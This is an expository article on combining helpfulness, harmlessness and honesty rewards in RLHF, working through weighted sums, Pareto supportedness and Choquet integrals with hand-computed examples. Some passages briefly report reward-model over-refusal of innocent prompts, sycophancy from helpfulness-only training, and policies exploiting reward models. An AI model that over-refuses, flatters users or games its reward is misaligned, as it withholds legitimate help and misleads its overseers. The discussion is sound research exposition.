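# Choquet Aggregation of Helpfulness, Harmlessness and Honesty Rewards in RLHF, and the Trade-offs It Can Reach

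## How several objectives become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

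People usually want an answer to be helpful, harmless and honest, but the training algorithm needs a single number for each response. Developers often score each quality separately and add the scores with fixed weights. This sum is easy to compute, but some responses can't get the highest reward under any choice of weights.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Human raters see a prompt x with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, then learns to predict those choices. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns a difference between two rewards into a probability:

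P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged, and a raw reward of 6 means nothing on its own.

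Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy and the symbol π, writes responses; the reward model scores each complete response; and an algorithm shifts π towards the responses that score well. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π writes, and π₀ is a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π shifts towards text to which π₀ gives little probability. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce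 text that scores highly but that no rater would like.

### One reward model or several

Lambert writes that, at best, modelling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". Developers can choose where this compression happens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reports that some developers currently train a single reward model on all the comparisons, while others train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their outputs using a rule of thumb. The choice matters when the two goals conflict, as when a user wants help with something that may be dangerous.

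In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) give the most detailed evidence for keeping the objectives separate. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons with a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. A third of the models were trained on only the helpfulness part, a third on only the harmlessness part, and a third on both. XSTest is a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous. On it, the harmlessness-only models ranked the refusal higher in 99% of cases where refusing was right, but ranked the answer higher in only 6% of cases where answering was right, so a harmlessness score is not enough on its own.

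The mixed models also failed many test items that a specialised model got right. Of the items that at least one of the two specialised models got right, Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed model got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because two specialised models that disagree will between them get nearly every item right. In direct comparisons, the mixed models did about as well as the helpful-only models on the easy AlpacaEval items, scoring 88% against 87%. They did much worse on adversarial items, which penalise answers that are helpful only on the surface. On one such set they scored 21%, while the harmless-only models scored 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half the neurons they linked to the two objectives were shared, and that copying in activations from one specialised model or the other pushed the mixed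 model in opposite directions. All these models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and a much larger reward model might have room for both objectives.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) separates the objectives by prompt. It scores responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for general preference, and reports that this worked better than using one preference reward for every prompt. Each response gets only one of these scores, so the designers never had to decide how much safety a given amount of help is worth within a response.

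Neither experiment included honesty, so the case for scoring it separately rests more on argument. A rater who compares two answers for helpfulness may well favour the one that agrees with them, and Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, lists sycophancy among the failures of models trained for helpfulness alone. In Paunova's scheme, an honesty reward scores calibration and the admission of uncertainty. Paunova estimates that rating each quality separately costs two to three times as much as collecting one overall preference.

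### The weighted sum

With three reward models in hand, each response has a score vector, the list of its scores on the three objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general arrangement as a vector of rewards plus a utility function that maps the vector to one number. The simplest utility function is the weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · harmlessness + w₃ · honesty

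The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Training then continues as before, with R in place of r. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this approach is appealing because it turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward, but they caution that it may not capture the behaviour people intended.

Weighted sums are common in work on language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, used them as the baseline when training models to solve mathematics problems, with weights such as 0.5 for a correct answer and 0.25 each for conciseness and clarity. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on HH-RLHF and varied their relative weight to trace the trade-off. To keep the comparison fair, it held the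 KL divergence at 0.1 for every weight instead of fixing β, because the same β can allow more drift under some weights than others.

The weights express how much each objective matters, and they also convert between units. If harmlessness scores spread twice as widely as helpfulness scores, equal weights give harmlessness twice the influence. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, a study of optimisation tools for business users, lists differing scales and units among the reasons people find such weights hard to interpret. Fitting two Bradley-Terry models separately does not produce a common scale, on which a 6 for harmlessness and a 6 for helpfulness are equally good, so using one requires an extra assumption.

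### Responses that no weights select

Suppose that such a scale does exist, running from 0 to 10, and set honesty aside for the moment. A user asks how to get into a locked phone that may or may not be theirs. Three responses are available, with invented scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 9 | 1 |
| B: flat refusal | 1 | 9 |
| C: vague outline of the method | 4 | 4 |

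On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, A is at the lower right and B is at the upper left. The straight line between them passes through (5, 5), so C, at (4, 4), lies a little below it.

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three responses are Pareto-optimal. Moving from C to A gains helpfulness but loses harmlessness, and moving from C to B does the reverse. In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) calls a Pareto-optimal option supported if it is best under some set of non-negative weights, and unsupported otherwise.

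C is unsupported. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness:

R(A) = 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w,  R(B) = 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w,  R(C) = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

[R(A) + R(B)] / 2 = 5 > 4 = R(C)

Two numbers that average 5 cannot both be below 5, so for every w at least one of A and B beats C. Whether C can win depends only on where it lies relative to the line. Had C scored (6, 6), above the line, it would have won for any w between 3/8 and 5/8. At (5, 5), on the line, it would tie with A and B at w = 1/2 and lose at every other weight.

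The same test works for any finite set of options and any number of objectives. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*, state it for costs to be minimised. For scores to be maximised, an option is supported exactly when no weighted average of the other Pareto-optimal options beats it on every objective. Here the even average of A and B is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both. In the geometric version given by Lu and colleagues, the weights set the tilt of a straight line (a plane for three objectives), and maximising the weighted sum slides that line outward as far as the options allow. The last option the line touches wins, and that is never a point in a dent of the frontier. Lu and colleagues also apply this to whole trained models, which is a further step because a model can randomise among its responses.

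Textbooks differ on whether an option counts as supported if it is best only when some objectives have zero weight. If we add honesty back and all three responses score 9 on it, a weighted sum with all its weight on honesty rates them equally. C then ties for best, which makes it supported under Bachtler's definition. With any positive weight on the other two objectives, C loses as before. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, therefore reserve "supported" for options that win with strictly positive weights, and call options like C weakly supported. We use the looser definition here. The two definitions agree when there are two objectives and finitely many options.

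In combinatorial problems, such as choosing routes through a network or items for a knapsack, unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones, as Könen and Stiglmayr note. These results do not settle whether the same is true of the responses a language model could give to a prompt, which is an empirical question.

### Compensation

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective offset a very low score on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, gaining one point of helpfulness makes up for losing one point of harmlessness, whether harmlessness falls from 9 to 8 or from 1 to 0. Response A, which scores 9 and 1, gets the same total as a response that scores 5 on both. This property is called compensation, and people often want it, because a slightly curt answer with excellent content deserves a good mark. It seems less suitable when the low score should disqualify the response.

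Developers who don't want A's helpfulness to compensate for its harm can put more weight on harmlessness. In the phone example, this never makes C win, because the winner switches directly from full instructions to flat refusal as soon as w falls below 1/2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes similar failures in real models, which become over-cautious when training favours safety and unsafe when it favours helpfulness, though a weighted sum is only one possible cause of this pattern.

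Other ways of combining scores limit compensation. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that gives truly unsafe content zero, however helpful it is. Paunova lists a multiplicative rule, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, A and B each get √(9 × 1) = 3 and C gets √(4 × 4) = 4, so C, the vague outline, scores highest. Neussel and Stein study a related method that rescales each objective nonlinearly before adding, which can turn an unsupported option into a supported one. Ceyhan mentions a family of functions, built around a target level for each objective, that can reach every Pareto-optimal option if the optimisation is exact. Because different methods can reach C, reaching it does not show that a method is the right one.

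The Choquet integral, another candidate, gives a weight to every group of objectives, so helpfulness and harmlessness together can have more weight than the sum of their separate weights. This might recover options that weighted sums miss, but those options may not be worth recovering. C is mediocre on both objectives, and a model that chose between A and B with equal probability would average 5 on each. But half of the people who asked would then get full instructions for breaking into a phone. Someone who would rather everyone got the vague outline has a preference that no weighted sum of these scores can express.

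## Three responses scored by hand with a Choquet integral

A Choquet integral over three objectives is simple enough to compute by hand, and doing so shows how weights on groups of objectives change which response scores highest.

### From electric charge to decision analysis

*Theory of capacities* (Choquet, 1954) started from a question about Newtonian capacity, which measures how much electric charge a body can hold at a given potential. Choquet wanted to know whether approximating a set from inside gives the same capacity as approximating it from outside. To answer this, he made a systematic study of non-additive set functions. These give every set a number, but the number for two separate sets taken together need not be the sum of their two numbers.

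Sugeno independently arrived at similar functions in a 1974 doctoral thesis in Tokyo and named them fuzzy measures. Japanese engineers soon used them to rate things on several criteria at once. *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* (Grabisch, 1996) described this work for European researchers, with applications that ranged from the strength of wooden beams to the taste of coffee. It dates the first application of Choquet's version to 1988, when Tanaka and Sugeno used it to evaluate colour prints. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) says the use of Choquet's version in the theory of decisions under uncertainty began at about the same time, with Schmeidler's work.

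### A weight for every group

Write H for helpfulness, S for harmlessness (safety) and T for honesty (truthfulness). A capacity v gives each set of objectives a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, the full set gets 1, and adding an objective to a set never lowers its number. The example below uses these invented values:

| Set | H | S | T | HS | HT | ST | HST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
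| v | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 |

Each value is the total score, as a fraction of the maximum, for a response that is perfect on the objectives in the set and scores 0 on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 10, a response that scored 10 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else would get a total of 1.0. One that scored 10 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0 for honesty, would get 7.5. A weighted sum with the same weights for the individual objectives would give it only 3.5.

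This freedom requires choosing more values than a weighted sum does. Lust and Rolland (2013) note in *On the computation of Choquet optimal solutions in multicriteria decision contexts* that a Choquet integral over p objectives requires 2ᵖ − 2 values. A weighted sum requires p − 1. The Choquet integral therefore needs six values for three objectives and 1,022 for ten.

### The sorted form

Suppose the user with the locked phone gets three new responses, this time with honesty scores as well. The letters A, B and C now stand for these:

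| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| B: general advice on regaining access | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C: nearly a refusal | 2 | 10 | 7 |

To compute the Choquet integral, sort a response's scores from lowest to highest and climb through them. Each step up counts in proportion to the capacity of the objectives that are still at or above that level. In symbols, for scores x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₚ₎ and x₍₀₎ = 0,

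Ch(x) = Σᵢ [x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎] · v(Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ contains the objectives in positions i to p of the sorted list. Sorting only makes sense if the scores share a common scale, since it compares a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score directly.

Response A reaches level 1 on all three objectives. From 1 to 7 only helpfulness and honesty remain, and from 7 to 9 only helpfulness does:

Ch(A) = 1 × v(HST) + 6 × v(HT) + 2 × v(H) = 1 + 3.30 + 0.20 = 4.50

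Response B reaches level 5 on everything and then has one more point of honesty:

Ch(B) = 5 × v(HST) + 1 × v(T) = 5 + 0.35 = 5.35

Response C loses helpfulness at level 2 and honesty at level 7:

Ch(C) = 2 × v(HST) + 5 × v(ST) + 3 × v(S) = 2 + 2.00 + 0.75 = 4.75

So B has the highest total. Most of that total comes from the level that all three of its scores reach, whereas for A and C, groups with low capacities weight most of the rise to the highest score.

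The same arithmetic shows how much raising one score increases the Choquet integral. Helpfulness is already A's highest score, so one more point of it adds v(H) = 0.10. Helpfulness is C's lowest score, so one more point adds v(HST) − v(ST) = 0.60. In a weighted sum, one more point of helpfulness would add the same amount for both responses.

B's win depends on the capacity, but not on these exact values. With the other values fixed, B stays ahead of C as long as v(ST) is below 0.52, and ahead of A as long as v(HT) is below about 0.69. If harmlessness and honesty were additive, v(ST) would be 0.60 and C would win. The method allows a developer to choose such a capacity if they think a near-refusal is the best answer to this user.

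### Why no weighted sum selects B

Responses A and C average (5.5, 5.5, 7), which beats B's (5, 5, 6) on every objective. Like the vague outline earlier, B therefore loses under every choice of weights, here by at least half a point. It is still Pareto-optimal, because it is more harmless than A and more helpful than C. B is therefore unsupported, yet this Choquet integral selects it.

Some motivating examples for the method don't meet this test. Grabisch compares three pupils by their marks in mathematics, physics and literature: a scientist with (18, 16, 10), a literary pupil with (10, 12, 18) and an all-rounder with (14, 15, 15). With weights in the ratio 3:3:2, the scientist comes first. With Grabisch's capacity, which treats mathematics and physics as largely redundant, the all-rounder comes first. But a weighted sum can also put the all-rounder first. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give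 the pupils scores of 14.2, 13.8 and 14.7, so a school willing to give literature more weight wouldn't need a capacity.

Grabisch and Labreuche give an example that a weighted sum cannot represent. A decision maker prefers an option with scores (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and is indifferent between the last two. A weighted sum must then use equal weights, which give the balanced option 0.4 and the others 0.5. With a capacity of 0.3 for each criterion alone and 1 for both, the Choquet integral gives the balanced option 0.4 and the others 0.3.

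### Möbius masses

The table of capacities doesn't show directly which objectives interact, since v(HS) = 0.75 includes whatever H and S are worth separately. The Möbius mass m of a set is what remains of its capacity after subtracting the masses of all its smaller subsets. For single objectives it equals the capacity. For the pairs:

m(HS) = 0.75 − 0.10 − 0.25 = +0.40

m(HT) = 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.35 = +0.10

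m(ST) = 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.20

These six masses already add up to 1, so m(HST) = 0. This capacity is 2-additive because only single objectives and pairs have nonzero masses. With ten objectives, a 2-additive capacity has 55 masses that must add up to 1, so developers would choose 54 values instead of the 1,022 for a general capacity. With three objectives, they would choose five instead of six.

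The masses give a second formula for the same integral:

Ch(x) = Σ_G m(G) · min{xᵢ : i in G}

The sum runs over all non-empty sets G. It agrees with the sorted form because each v(Gᵢ) is a sum of masses. As the calculation climbs, it counts the mass of a set at every level until the set's lowest score drops out, so the mass ends up multiplied by that lowest score. The totals break down as follows:

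| Part of the total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objectives | 3.60 | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| HS: 0.40 × lower of the two scores | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| HT: 0.10 × lower of the two scores | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ST: −0.20 × lower of the two scores | −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| Ch | 4.50 | 5.35 | 4.75 |

C would win easily if only the single objectives counted. The pair of helpfulness and harmlessness adds 2.00 points to B's score, 0.80 to C's and 0.40 to A's. C also loses the most from the overlap between harmlessness and honesty because it scores well on both.

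A positive mass on a pair means the two criteria are complements, so here helpfulness and harmlessness are worth more together than separately. Honesty and harmlessness are substitutes because their mass, m(ST), is negative, and a response that is already honest therefore gains less by also being harmless. m(ST) cannot fall below −0.25, because adding harmlessness to honesty would then lower the capacity, which the definition forbids.

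With more objectives, two of them might complement each other in some company and not in other company. The interaction index averages over these cases. For objectives i and j, it is the weighted average, over every group G of the other objectives, of

v(G with i and j) − v(G with i) − v(G with j) + v(G)

For helpfulness and harmlessness, G is either empty or contains only honesty. When G is empty, the calculation gives 0.75 − 0.10 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.40. When G contains honesty, it gives 1 − 0.55 − 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.40, so the interaction index is 0.40. In a 2-additive capacity, the index of a pair always equals its Möbius mass. *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral* (Marichal, 2000) traces the index to Owen's 1972 work in game theory. Murofushi and Soneda proposed it for decision analysis in 1993.

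Marichal distinguishes correlation between criteria from complementarity and substitutability in the strict sense. Correlation is a fact about the options, and the scores can be checked for it, for example by seeing whether harmless responses also tend to be honest. It may be a reason to choose a negative interaction, as with mathematics and physics in Grabisch's school. Complementarity and substitutability are opinions about what matters, so they can't be inferred from the scores. The mass of −0.20 could therefore mean that the harmlessness and honesty scores partly measure the same thing, or that people care less about one when they have the other.

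The three sorted calculations never use v(HS), the capacity that produces the large positive mass, because no response has helpfulness and harmlessness as its two highest scores. Any permitted value of v(HS) would give the same totals. The value 0.75 comes from making the capacity 2-additive, because given the other five values, it is the only one that leaves no mass on HST, the set of all three. With v(HS) = 0.35, the pair would have no mass, HST would have 0.40, and B would still win with 5.35. A reader couldn't tell from these three totals alone whether helpfulness complements harmlessness as a pair or only when honesty is also present.

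### Shapley weights

How important is helpfulness overall? Its own capacity is only 0.10, which makes it look minor, but it adds much more to a group that already contains harmlessness. The Shapley weight, which comes from game theory, averages what an objective adds over all the orders in which the objectives could join the group. Three objectives have six possible orders. Helpfulness comes first in two of them and adds 0.10. It comes second after harmlessness in one and adds 0.50, and second after honesty in one and adds 0.20. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.60:

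φ(H) = (2 × 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.60) / 6 = 0.35

There is a shortcut through the masses. Each objective gets its own mass plus an equal share of the mass of every larger set it belongs to, which here means half of each pair:

φ(H) = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35

φ(S) = 0.25 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.35

φ(T) = 0.35 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.30

Shapley weights always add up to 1, so they can be used as the weights of an ordinary weighted sum. This would give A 5.60, B 5.30 and C 6.30, so C would win and B would come last. Marichal calls weighted sums with Shapley weights "unattractive" because they have all the usual limits of a weighted sum, even though their weights come from a capacity.

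Grabisch and Labreuche give a formula for 2-additive capacities that shows exactly what the Shapley weights leave out:

Ch(x) = Σᵢ φ(i) · xᵢ − ½ Σ I(i, j) · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

I(i, j) is the interaction index, and the second sum runs over pairs. Unequal scores lower the total when two objectives are complementary and raise it when they are substitutable. A and C both have a gap of 8 points between helpfulness and harmlessness, so each loses ½ × 0.40 × 8 = 1.60. B has no such gap. With the smaller corrections for the other two pairs included, the net change is −1.10 for A, +0.05 for B and −1.55 for C.

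The capacity can also be written as a recipe in which every coefficient is positive, using the higher score of a substitutable pair:

Ch(x) = 0.10H + 0.05S + 0.15T + 0.40 min(H, S) + 0.10 min(H, T) + 0.20 max(S, T)

The coefficients add up to 1, so each can be read as a share of the reward. Forty percent of the reward depends on whichever of helpfulness and harmlessness is lower, and 20% on whichever of harmlessness and honesty is higher. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses this form inside an image classifier. It passes unrestricted parameters through a softmax, whose outputs are positive and add up to 1, so gradient descent can adjust the coefficients while keeping the Choquet integral valid. The paper also reports that this form can express every 2-additive capacity.

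### Familiar rules as special cases

Several common ways of combining scores are Choquet integrals with particular capacities. To see this, regroup the sorted form so that each score appears once:

Ch(x) = Σᵢ x₍ᵢ₎ · [v(Gᵢ) − v(Gᵢ₊₁)]

The last set, Gₚ₊₁, is empty. The bracket is the capacity that disappears when the objective in position i drops out.

If the capacity is additive, meaning that each set's value is the sum of its members' values, the bracket is always the objective's own weight and the integral is a weighted sum. If every set except the full one has capacity 0, only the lowest score has a non-zero bracket, so the integral is the minimum. If every non-empty set has capacity 1, only the highest score has a non-zero bracket, so the integral is the maximum.

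Suppose instead that the capacity depends only on how many objectives a set contains, with v₁ for one objective and v₂ for two. The highest score then gets weight v₁, the middle score v₂ − v₁ and the lowest 1 − v₂, whichever objectives they belong to. This is an ordered weighted average, which Yager introduced in 1988. The median belongs to this family too, with v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1. The rules treat the three responses quite differently:

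| Rule | Capacity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1/3 for one objective, 2/3 for two | 5.67 | 5.33 | 6.33 |
| Minimum | 0 except for HST | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum | 1 for every non-empty set | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Ordered weighted average | 0.2 for one objective, 0.4 for two | 3.80 | 5.20 | 4.60 |

The minimum selects B, and so does this ordered weighted average, which puts 0.6 on the lowest score. If the other two weights are equal, B wins whenever the lowest score has more than half the weight. An ordered weighted average is simpler to specify than a full capacity, but it cannot distinguish between objectives. It gives a dangerous response with scores (9, 1, 7) the same total as a dishonest one with scores (7, 9, 1).

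A capacity can also give one objective a veto. If every set without harmlessness has capacity 0, the total can never exceed the harmlessness score. Setting v(H), v(T) and v(HT) to 0 in the running example brings A down to 1.00 and leaves C at 4.75. B still has the highest total, at 5.00.

The Sugeno integral uses the same capacities as the Choquet integral but combines them with the scores differently. At each step of the sorted list, it takes the smaller of the score and the capacity, then returns the largest of these values. With the scores divided by 10, A gets 0.55, B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.40, so A wins. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of integral as well as the capacity.

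### The product of the scores also selects B

Multiplying the scores, as in the rule that Paunova lists, is much simpler and reaches the same result:

A: 9 × 1 × 7 = 63

B: 5 × 5 × 6 = 150

C: 2 × 10 × 7 = 140

B also wins under the plain product, which doesn't require choosing a capacity. The product is not a Choquet integral, because doubling every score multiplies the product by eight but would only double a Choquet integral. The cube root of the product would also double, and it would rank the responses in the same order as the product. So in this example a Choquet integral can select B, the unsupported response, but isn't needed to do so.

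Unlike the Choquet integral, the product can rank the responses differently when the scale starts at a different number. Suppose the developers number the same scale from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, which adds one point to every score. The products become 160 for A, 252 for B and 264 for C, so C ranks first. The Choquet totals each rise by exactly 1, to 5.50, 6.35 and 5.75, and B stays first. Marichal gives this stability as the reason for using the minimum instead of the product in the Möbius form. With the minimum, changing the units of all the scores or moving their common zero changes the total in the same way, so the ranking stays the same.

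The zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so developers would have to decide what counts as zero helpfulness or zero harmlessness before multiplying such rewards. In this example, moving that zero by one changes the top-scoring response from balanced advice to a near-refusal.

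## Which trade-offs a Choquet integral can select: the Lust and Rolland experiments

In the locked-phone example, one capacity selected balanced advice that no weighted sum would select. There are other Pareto-optimal options that no capacity can select. Thibaut Lust and Antoine Rolland worked out exactly which options these are and counted them in several optimisation problems.

The decision maker must choose one option from a fixed, finite list and cannot randomize between options. An option is reachable if at least one capacity gives it the highest total, alone or in a tie.

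### Two weighted sums and a kink

With two objectives, a capacity has only two free values. Let a be the capacity of helpfulness alone and b the capacity of harmlessness alone. For a helpfulness score h and a harmlessness score s, the sorted form becomes

Ch(h, s) = a·h + (1 − a)·s  if h ≥ s

Ch(h, s) = (1 − b)·h + b·s  if s ≥ h

This is a weighted sum on each side of the line h = s. On a graph, the options with a given total form two straight pieces that meet on that line. If a + b = 1, the pieces have the same slope and the integral is an ordinary weighted sum. If a + b is below 1, the objectives are complements and the pieces form a corner that points towards the origin. This corner can fit into a dent in the frontier where a straight line can't, but it always lies on the line h = s.

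Here are six invented options, scored from 0 to 25 for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Option | Supported | Reachable | Total with a = 0.1, b = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 22) | yes | yes | 15.00 |
| (6, 20) | no | yes | 15.10 |
| (7, 18) | no | no | 14.15 |
| (10, 16) | no | no | 13.90 |
| (22, 14) | yes | yes | 14.80 |
| (24, 8) | yes | yes | 9.60 |

All six options are Pareto-optimal. The straight line from (2, 22) to (22, 14) passes above the three options between them, so no weighted sum selects those three. The Choquet integral with the capacity in the last column selects (6, 20).

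No capacity selects the other two options, (7, 18) and (10, 16). Option (7, 18) needs b ≤ 1/3 to match (6, 20), but b ≥ 7/11 to match (22, 14), even with a = 0. For (10, 16), the same two comparisons require b ≤ 1/2 and b ≥ 2/3. Although (10, 16) has the smallest gap between its scores, its lower score is 10, while that of (22, 14) is 14, so even a rule based only on the lowest score ranks (22, 14) higher.

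Lust and Rolland (2013), in *Choquet optimal set in biobjective combinatorial optimization*, turn this into a general test. They take the option whose lower score is highest, here (22, 14), and create a fictitious option m with that lower score on both objectives, here (14, 14). They then split the real options along the line of equal scores and add m to each half. An option is reachable exactly when some weighted sum selects it from its half, with m included.

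In the half where harmlessness is higher, the line from (6, 20) to (14, 14) passes through (7, 19.25) and (10, 17), above both unreachable options. Without the fictitious option m, (10, 16) would pass the test, because it is the most helpful option in its half. The option m represents the options in the other half. Setting a = 0 gives each of those options its lowest possible value, which is its lower score, but the best of them still gets 14.

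### Three or more objectives

Lust and Rolland later extended the test to any number of objectives. To test whether a candidate is reachable, they order the objectives by its scores, from highest to lowest. They then go through every option's scores in this order and replace each one with the lowest score so far. The candidate's own scores don't change, because they are already in falling order. The candidate is reachable exactly when some weighted sum of the adjusted scores selects it.

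Lust (2024), in *Exploring New Horizons in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, gives an example with four bikes, scored out of 20 for speed, weight and comfort. The candidate is the gravel bike:

| Bike | Speed, weight, comfort | Lowest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 17, 18, 7 | 17, 17, 7 |
| Mountain | 11, 9, 15 | 11, 9, 9 |
| Gravel | 14, 14, 10 | 14, 14, 10 |
| City | 9, 8, 17 | 9, 8, 8 |

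The gravel bike is unsupported, because an average of 60% road bike and 40% mountain bike scores (14.6, 14.4, 10.2), which is higher than the gravel bike on all three scores. But the gravel bike has the best third score on the adjusted list, and it is reachable there because weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give it 11.6, ahead of the road bike at 11.0, the mountain bike at 9.4 and the city bike at 8.2.

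For the first direction of the proof, suppose the candidate wins under some capacity. With the objectives in the candidate's order, its Choquet integral is a weighted sum, and each weight is the amount the capacity grows when the next objective is added to the group. Replacing another option's scores with their running minimum can't raise that option's Choquet integral, and it puts the scores in the same order as the candidate's, so the same weights apply. The candidate therefore also wins on the adjusted list.

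For the other direction, suppose that weights λ₁, …, λₚ select the candidate from the adjusted list. Put a Möbius mass of λ₁ on the first objective, λ₂ on the first two together, and so on, up to λₚ on all of them. Each mass multiplies the lowest score in its set, so every option's Choquet integral is exactly the weighted sum of its adjusted scores:

Ch(z) = λ₁·z₁ + λ₂·min(z₁, z₂) + … + λₚ·min(z₁, …, zₚ)

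The candidate wins under this capacity. For the gravel bike, the masses are 0.2 on speed, 0.2 on speed and weight together, and 0.6 on all three.

A Choquet integral can always select the option with the highest minimum score by putting all the weight on the last term.

### Only complementarity adds reach

Every mass in that construction is zero or positive, so every option in the reachable set can be selected without substitutability. Lust's capacity for the bikes puts a mass of −0.4 on speed and weight, which makes them strong substitutes, but the masses above select the same bike without a negative mass. Substitutability may still describe someone's preferences correctly.

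For capacities whose interactions all go in one direction, there is also a shorter argument. A capacity v is submodular if, for all sets A and B,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

and supermodular if the inequality goes the other way. With two objectives, submodular means a + b ≥ 1 and supermodular means a + b ≤ 1. As Martin and Perny (2020), in *New Computational Models for the Choquet Integral*, explain, a submodular capacity makes the integral the maximum of a set of weighted sums, and a supermodular one makes it the minimum. The two-objective formula shows why. If a + b ≥ 1, then a is at least 1 − b, so the integral gives helpfulness the larger of its two possible weights whenever helpfulness is the higher score.

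Suppose that x wins under a submodular capacity, and let λ be the weighted sum that gives x its maximum. For every other option z,

λ·x = Ch(x) ≥ Ch(z) ≥ λ·z

The last step holds because Ch(z) is the largest of the weighted sums, and λ gives one of them. So x also wins under λ and is therefore supported, in the looser sense that allows zero weights. Under a supermodular capacity, Ch(z) is the smallest of the weighted sums, so that step fails and an unsupported option can win.

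Galand, Perny and Spanjaard (2008), in *A branch and bound algorithm for Choquet optimization in multicriteria problems*, start from a preference that people might want to express, which they call preference for interior points. If several score vectors have the same overall score, any weighted average of them should have at least that overall score. A Choquet integral satisfies this condition exactly when its capacity is supermodular, if the scores are to be maximised, or submodular, if they are costs to be minimised. Martin and Perny trace the result to work on portfolios, where the same condition describes a preference for diversification.

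They illustrate it with options that score (9, 1), (7, 2), (4, 3), (2, 7) and (1, 9). With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the integral is a weighted sum and (9, 1) wins. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, (7, 2) wins, and with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, (4, 3) wins. As the complementarity grows, the winner becomes more balanced, but its total score falls from 10 to 9 to 7. Whether (4, 3) is a sensible compromise depends on how bad a score of 1 is.

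### Counting solutions with two objectives

How many more options does a Choquet integral reach in practice? Lust and Rolland first counted them in the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack within a weight limit. Each item had two profits, and the objectives were the two total profits. They then turned to spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network without loops. Each link had two costs, so the objectives were two totals to be minimised. These are averages over ten instances of each kind:

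| Problem | Weighted sum | Choquet | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, random profits, 400 items | 68.4 | 71.3 | 1,713.3 |
| Knapsack, uncorrelated profits, 500 items | 111.9 | 115.9 | 7,112.1 |
| Spanning tree, random costs, 25 points | 40.8 | 42.8 | 219.7 |
| Spanning tree, hard instances, 25 points | 27.2 | 37.6 | 112.4 |

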